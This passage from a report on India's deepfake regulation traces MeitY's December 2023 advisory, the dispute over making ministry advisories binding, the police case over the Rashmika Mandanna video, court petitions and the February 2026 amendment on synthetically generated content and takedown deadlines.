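- be in writing;
- specify the statutory provision or other legal basis for it;
- specify which intermediaries it covers and what they have to do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules.

The December 2023 advisory would have passed some of these tests more easily than others. It was in writing, it went to all intermediaries, and it cited Rule 3(1)(b). MeitY could have defended the login reminders as consistent with the rules, because a duty to notify users at least once a year allows more frequent notices. The direction to identify and remove deepfakes would have been harder to defend, because a platform could have argued that a general duty to search contradicts the much narrower one in Rule 4(4).

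MeitY's draft amendments would make compliance with its advisories mandatory, which suggests that it was not mandatory before. The ministry also said it wanted to "strengthen enforceability of Ministry directions". ThePrint read the draft as closing a gap, because no explicit rule had tied advisories to safe harbour and platforms could contest them or delay without a clearly defined statutory consequence. MeitY did call the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature", which might suggest that platforms had to follow its advisories all along, but this reading is less natural because a rule making compliance mandatory would then have little purpose.

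Apart from enforceability, MeitY said it wanted more legal certainty. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) also saw a practical purpose in letting the government adjust platforms' duties in response to events such as fraud campaigns and deepfake incidents. This is a serious argument for the draft, because the Mandanna video spread for three weeks before the outcry and a ministry can write a letter much faster than it can amend a rule.

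IFF objected that the same speed would leave platforms under a permanent threat. It warned that a platform could lose its protection for failing to follow any instrument, "however vague, however rapidly issued", and that companies would respond by removing too much content (PTI report in ThePrint, *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms’ compliance with advisories, SOPs*, 2026). It also argued that the IT Act gave MeitY no power to issue binding documents of this kind. Amnesty International (2026) added that the draft conflicted with Indian case law and came while challenges to the rules were still before the courts.

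Sarkar and colleagues set out the legal objection in the most detail. Section 87 allows the government to make rules about what due diligence requires. Draft Rule 3(4) would declare in advance that whatever the ministry later wrote was part of those requirements, without stating them itself. The government would also avoid section 87(3)'s requirement to lay rules before Parliament, because it would lay Rule 3(4) once and then issue binding advisories without laying any of them.

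Their argument against the substance of the rule is stronger than their argument about procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Atlas Cycle Industries v. State of Haryana* (1979) that the government's failure to lay an order before Parliament did not invalidate it, so a court might not strike down Rule 3(4) on that ground alone. On substance, *Kunal Kamra* supports them better than the 2021 Bombay High Court decision they cite as holding that Rule 9, on a code of ethics for digital publishers, exceeded the Act. That decision was an interim order suspending parts of the rule, not a final judgment.

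They also point out that the draft does not require MeitY to publish its advisories. The ministry declined to release the full text of the December letter when it was issued. Under the draft, it could make a similar letter binding and still withhold the text from users whose posts platforms removed because of it. The requirement that every advisory be consistent with the Act and the rules offers some protection. But MeitY would be the first to judge whether its own letter was consistent, and a platform that disagreed would have to risk losing its safe harbour to find out whether it was right.

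The amendment rules were still a draft in April 2026, but some lawyers wrote as if they had already been made. On 23 April, *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Sundaram, 2026) described them as "promulgated". Such rules take effect only when the government notifies them by publishing them in the official Gazette, and MeitY had left the notification number and starting date blank. In August an official told the *Hindustan Times* that the ministry might notify the provision on advisories separately from the rest of the draft (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). By early December there were no reports that it had done so.

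MeitY kept issuing advisories in the meantime. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that one called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the affected users, including the action taken and the alleged violation. Without a notified Rule 3(4), a platform that declines to do this risks its safe harbour only if an existing provision requires it to tell the user.

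## How the advisory was enforced and what replaced it

On 16 January 2024, three weeks after MeitY sent the advisory, Rajeev Chandrasekhar described platforms' compliance as "mixed". He promised amended IT Rules within a week, according to The Hindu's *Mixed response to advisory on Deepfakes; government to notify tighter IT rules* (2024). The next amendment came 21 months later and dealt with official removal orders. Rules on deepfakes followed in February 2026. No public record shows MeitY penalising a platform over the advisory before then.

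### Compliance in early 2024

The day before Chandrasekhar spoke, the retired cricketer Sachin Tendulkar complained about a deepfake of himself. Chandrasekhar said the government would write the advisory's contents into the rules and was ready to block platforms that took a casual attitude to deepfakes. He did not say which platforms had failed to comply, or with which directions.

The ministry had told platforms how to amend their terms of use, but he conceded that this "prescription is not there in the rules". He planned to see whether platforms complied anyway and to make the changes compulsory if they did not. He also said that keeping harmful content off a platform was not a matter of "best effort", although Rule 3(1)(b) requires only reasonable efforts. The threat to block platforms also had a weak basis, because Section 69A of the IT Act allows the government to block online content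 on grounds such as national security and public order, but not for failure to update terms of use.

On 9 February, MeitY told the Rajya Sabha that it was "regularly monitoring" compliance with the rules and the advisory, and that it wanted 100% compliance. It gave no compliance rate and mentioned no notice or sanction. Asked by the same member about plans to change the law, MeitY replied that it took suggestions from the public and listed its 2022 and 2023 amendments, but did not mention the amendment Chandrasekhar had promised for January.

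There is little other evidence of enforcement. No company seems to have announced reminders at every login. There is also no public sign that MeitY appointed the "Rule 7 officer" Chandrasekhar had promised, sent a platform a formal notice for ignoring the advisory, or persuaded a court to deny a platform safe harbour because of it. The ministry may have pressed companies in private, as it had at the November meetings. But lawyers writing on the legal site Mondaq in 2026 also concluded that MeitY's AI advisories lacked statutory force and "were not enforced thoroughly".

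### The advisories of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, with a general election weeks away, MeitY wrote to intermediaries again. It said they were failing in their due diligence, though it gave no examples, and asked them to do several things that the December letter, as far as its contents are known, had not:

- obtain the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India, and label the output as possibly unreliable;
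- make sure that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of elections;
- put a label or permanent metadata on synthetic media that could serve as a deepfake, to show which service had produced it or who had made it;
- report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

The letter did not say how to apply for permission, how long a decision would take or what made a model unreliable. IAPP reported that experts feared the requirement would stifle startups. Chandrasekhar then wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms, but the letter was addressed to all platforms.

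MeitY replaced the 1 March letter on 15 March, dropping the permission requirement and the status reports, which were due the next day. Those reports could have given the ministry its first systematic account of what platforms were doing about deepfakes. According to IAPP, the replacement kept the label for unreliable models, the directions on elections and unlawful content, and the duty to warn users. IAPP also thought it expanded the consequences of non-compliance, but the 1 March letter had already threatened platforms and users with prosecution under the IT Act and other criminal laws.

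The December advisory apparently stayed in place, with no more legal force than before. MeitY had written the 1 March letter "in addition to" it, and the replacement superseded only the March letter.

### The police investigation of the Mandanna video

Delhi Police got more results than the ministry did, although their case began more than six weeks before the advisory. They opened it on 10 November 2023 after a complaint from the Delhi Commission for Women, a state body, and asked Meta, which owns Instagram, for details that would identify the uploader.

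JURIST reported in late December that police had arrested four people, but police statements from that month contradict this. On 20 December, police said they had traced four suspects who had uploaded the video but not made it, according to Outlook India's *Rashmika Mandanna Deepfake Video*. ETV Bharat reported that officers had questioned the four and had not yet identified or arrested the maker. Singh wrote in *Eastern Eye* that information from Meta led police to three of them, but the suspects had deleted data from their accounts, which slowed the search.

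Police announced the arrest of the alleged maker of the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake on 20 January 2024, ten weeks after opening the case. The Tribune's *Creator of deepfake video of actress Rashmika Mandanna arrested from Andhra's Guntur* (2024) describes him as a 23-year-old engineering graduate who ran fan pages for Mandanna and two other actors and sold services such as video editing and Instagram promotion. Police said he posted the fake on 13 October to attract followers, and that the page grew from 90,000 to 108,000 followers in two weeks. When film stars began to condemn the video, he got scared, deleted it and renamed the page. Officers examined more than 500 accounts before finding him.

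The case was based on two forgery offences in the Indian Penal Code and on sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act, which cover identity theft and violation of bodily privacy. It did not include section 66D, on cheating by personation, which MeitY had cited to platforms three days before police opened the case. Leaving out section 66D makes sense if the motive was to gain followers. There are no public reports of a trial or a verdict.

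### The Delhi High Court petitions

Others went to court to try to make the government regulate deepfakes. Chaitanya Rohilla, a lawyer, petitioned the Delhi High Court in 2023, and Rajat Sharma, the journalist who chairs the broadcaster India TV, followed in 2024. Both wanted the authorities to block services that create deepfakes. A third petitioner, the model Kanchan Nagar, asked for section 66D to explicitly cover AI.

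MeitY gave the Delhi High Court a status report on 21 November 2024. The part reproduced in the court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) describes research and committees. The ministry was spending about 4.8 million rupees on a project to detect fake speech, and a government computing centre had built a detection program called FakeCheck, which some police agencies were testing. The passage does not mention the December advisory or action against any platform.

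MeitY had set up a committee on deepfakes only the day before, nearly eleven months after the advisory. Its nine places were reserved for officials, technical bodies, academics and a lawyer, with none for platforms or victims. The judges gave the government a week to name the members. They told the committee to study foreign law, including the European Union's, and to hear from platforms, telecom companies, victims and websites that provide deepfakes. They wanted a report within three months if possible.

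By 24 March 2025 the committee had met twice. MeitY asked for three more months, and the court set the next hearing for 21 July, as reported in The Week's *Deepfakes Delhi HC grants panel 3 months for comprehensive report* (2025). In its new status report, the ministry said that deepfakes had "no fixed definition" and that those targeting women had increased around state elections, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise* (2025). The committee was considering mandatory labels.

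ThePrint's account of the January meeting also gives a rare view of what platforms were doing a year after the advisory. Meta described a policy that let users disclose that they were uploading AI content, but warned that sophisticated actors could easily remove labels and watermarks. X said it took down deceptive synthetic media under its own policy. In this account, neither company mentioned the advisory.

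The committee does not appear to have published a final report. In November 2025, in a separate lawsuit over the use of Sharma's likeness, the Delhi High Court criticised platforms for acting too slowly and said people should not have to go to court to get deepfakes removed. It ordered YouTube to take down the videos at issue, according to Storyboard18's *Delhi High Court says users shouldn’t have to approach courts over deepfakes* (2025). Sharma had to go to court even though MeitY had asked platforms for easy reporting and prompt removal two years earlier.

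By then the government was drafting rules. In October 2025 it amended Rule 3(1)(d) to add safeguards to official removal orders, and separately published draft rules on synthetic media. According to The Daily Guardian's *Policing Deepfakes* (2025), on 4 December the Supreme Court disposed of a petition seeking licences for AI systems and mandatory labels, because the draft rules were already open for comment.

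### The amendment of February 2026

MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The ministry no longer had to rely on an advisory for the duties they contain, because these are formal rules.

The rules introduce the term "synthetically generated information" for audio, images or video created or altered by computer so that it appears real and depicts a person or event in a way likely to pass for a real one. The October draft had covered any "information" that reasonably appeared authentic, wording that Takshashila Institution's *Meity’s yet another definitional stretch* (2025) criticised as too broad. The final definition is longer but covers less, because it leaves out text and requires that the depiction be likely to pass for a real person or event. SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) nevertheless says the final version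 "significantly expanded" the definition.

The definition excludes routine good-faith editing, such as colour correction, noise reduction or compression, unless it materially distorts the meaning, according to MeitY guidance quoted by ThePrint. The garba clip of Modi's lookalike would not meet the definition, but the Mandanna face-swap clearly would. The altered still of Katrina Kaif would too, even if its maker used ordinary photo software, because the definition does not require AI.

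Bar and Bench (2026) reported that the amendment also states that "information" used for unlawful acts includes synthetic content. In 2023, MeitY had to argue that the existing bans on misinformation and impersonation covered deepfakes. Those bans remain, and it is now harder for platforms to dispute that the bans apply to AI-made media.

MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists the new time limits alongside the old ones. SCC Online (2026) gives the new interval for reminding users.

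| Duty | IT Rules in December 2023 | December 2023 advisory | IT Rules since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind users of the rules | Once a year | At every login | Once every three months |
| Label synthetic media | No duty | No known direction | Visible label and permanent metadata |
| Obey a court order or government notice to remove content | 36 hours | No known change | 3 hours |
| Act on a victim's complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | No known change | 2 hours |
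| Resolve most other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | No known change | 36 hours |

Chandrasekhar had said the contents of the advisory would be "firmly embedded" in the rules, but MeitY did not adopt the advisory's most distinctive demand, a reminder at every login. It did raise the minimum number of user notices from one a year to four. Platforms must now also warn users about the legal consequences of unlawful AI content, which the advisory had asked for in more general terms.

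The labelling requirement has a closer precedent in the letter of 1 March 2024. Services that help users make or spread synthetic media must label it prominently, and DW reported that nobody may suppress or remove the labels. Social platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and verify the answer, according to Republic World's *Centre Makes AI Content Labelling Mandatory To Counter Deepfake* (2026). Someone who makes a face-swap to win followers has good reason to answer no, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well platforms can detect fakes themselves. Meta's warning that labels are easy to remove also applies here.

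Platforms now have two hours to act after a person reports a fake of themselves, down from 24, and three hours to act on a court order, down from 36. The two-hour limit, like the old one, starts only with a complaint, so it might not have stopped the early spread of the Mandanna video.

Platforms may struggle to judge complaints within the two-hour limit, and Freshfields lists the limit's practicalities among the open questions about the rules. A company needs trained staff at all hours, and when they are unsure, removing a video is safer than leaving it up. That protects victims but also puts satire and genuine footage at risk.

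The largest change may be the duty to prevent unlawful synthetic content. Intermediaries must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", such as automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing it, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). In 2023 the rules' express provision on automated searches was much narrower. MeitY's advisory went beyond that provision by telling platforms to identify and remove deepfakes, and the ministry can now cite a rule when it asks for this. Freshfields considers the scope of the new duty another open question.

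### Enforcement since February 2026

MeitY issued these rules as an amendment on 10 February 2026. Its *Corrigenda* (2026), printed in the official Gazette on 26 February, identifies the amendment as notification G.S.R. 120(E) and corrects its references to India's new criminal codes. Some newspapers nevertheless later described the rules as proposals. On 6 August 2026 Jitin Prasada, now minister of state at MeitY, set out the new duties in the Lok Sabha, and the New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) wrongly presented them as draft amendments open for consultation. *India Cuts Social Media Content Removal Deadline* (Pandey, 2026), also written on 6 August, correctly traced the duties to the February amendment.

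The courts have begun to press platforms to follow the new rules. On 10 April 2026, in a public interest case about AI-generated videos, the Gujarat High Court told five intermediaries to explain how they were implementing the law. It also directed them to join Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices, and to meet the new deadlines, according to SCC Online's *AI Deepfakes and Digital Platforms*. The court described the issue as strict and uniform enforcement of the existing law, although the petitioner had argued that the law was inadequate. It set the next hearing for 8 May.

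MeitY does not appear to have published figures on how platforms are complying. Prasada's answer, as IANS reported it, covered the deadlines, the portal and several research projects on detection, but not how many notices officials had sent, how often platforms had missed the two-hour or three-hour limit, or whether any platform had lost its safe harbour.
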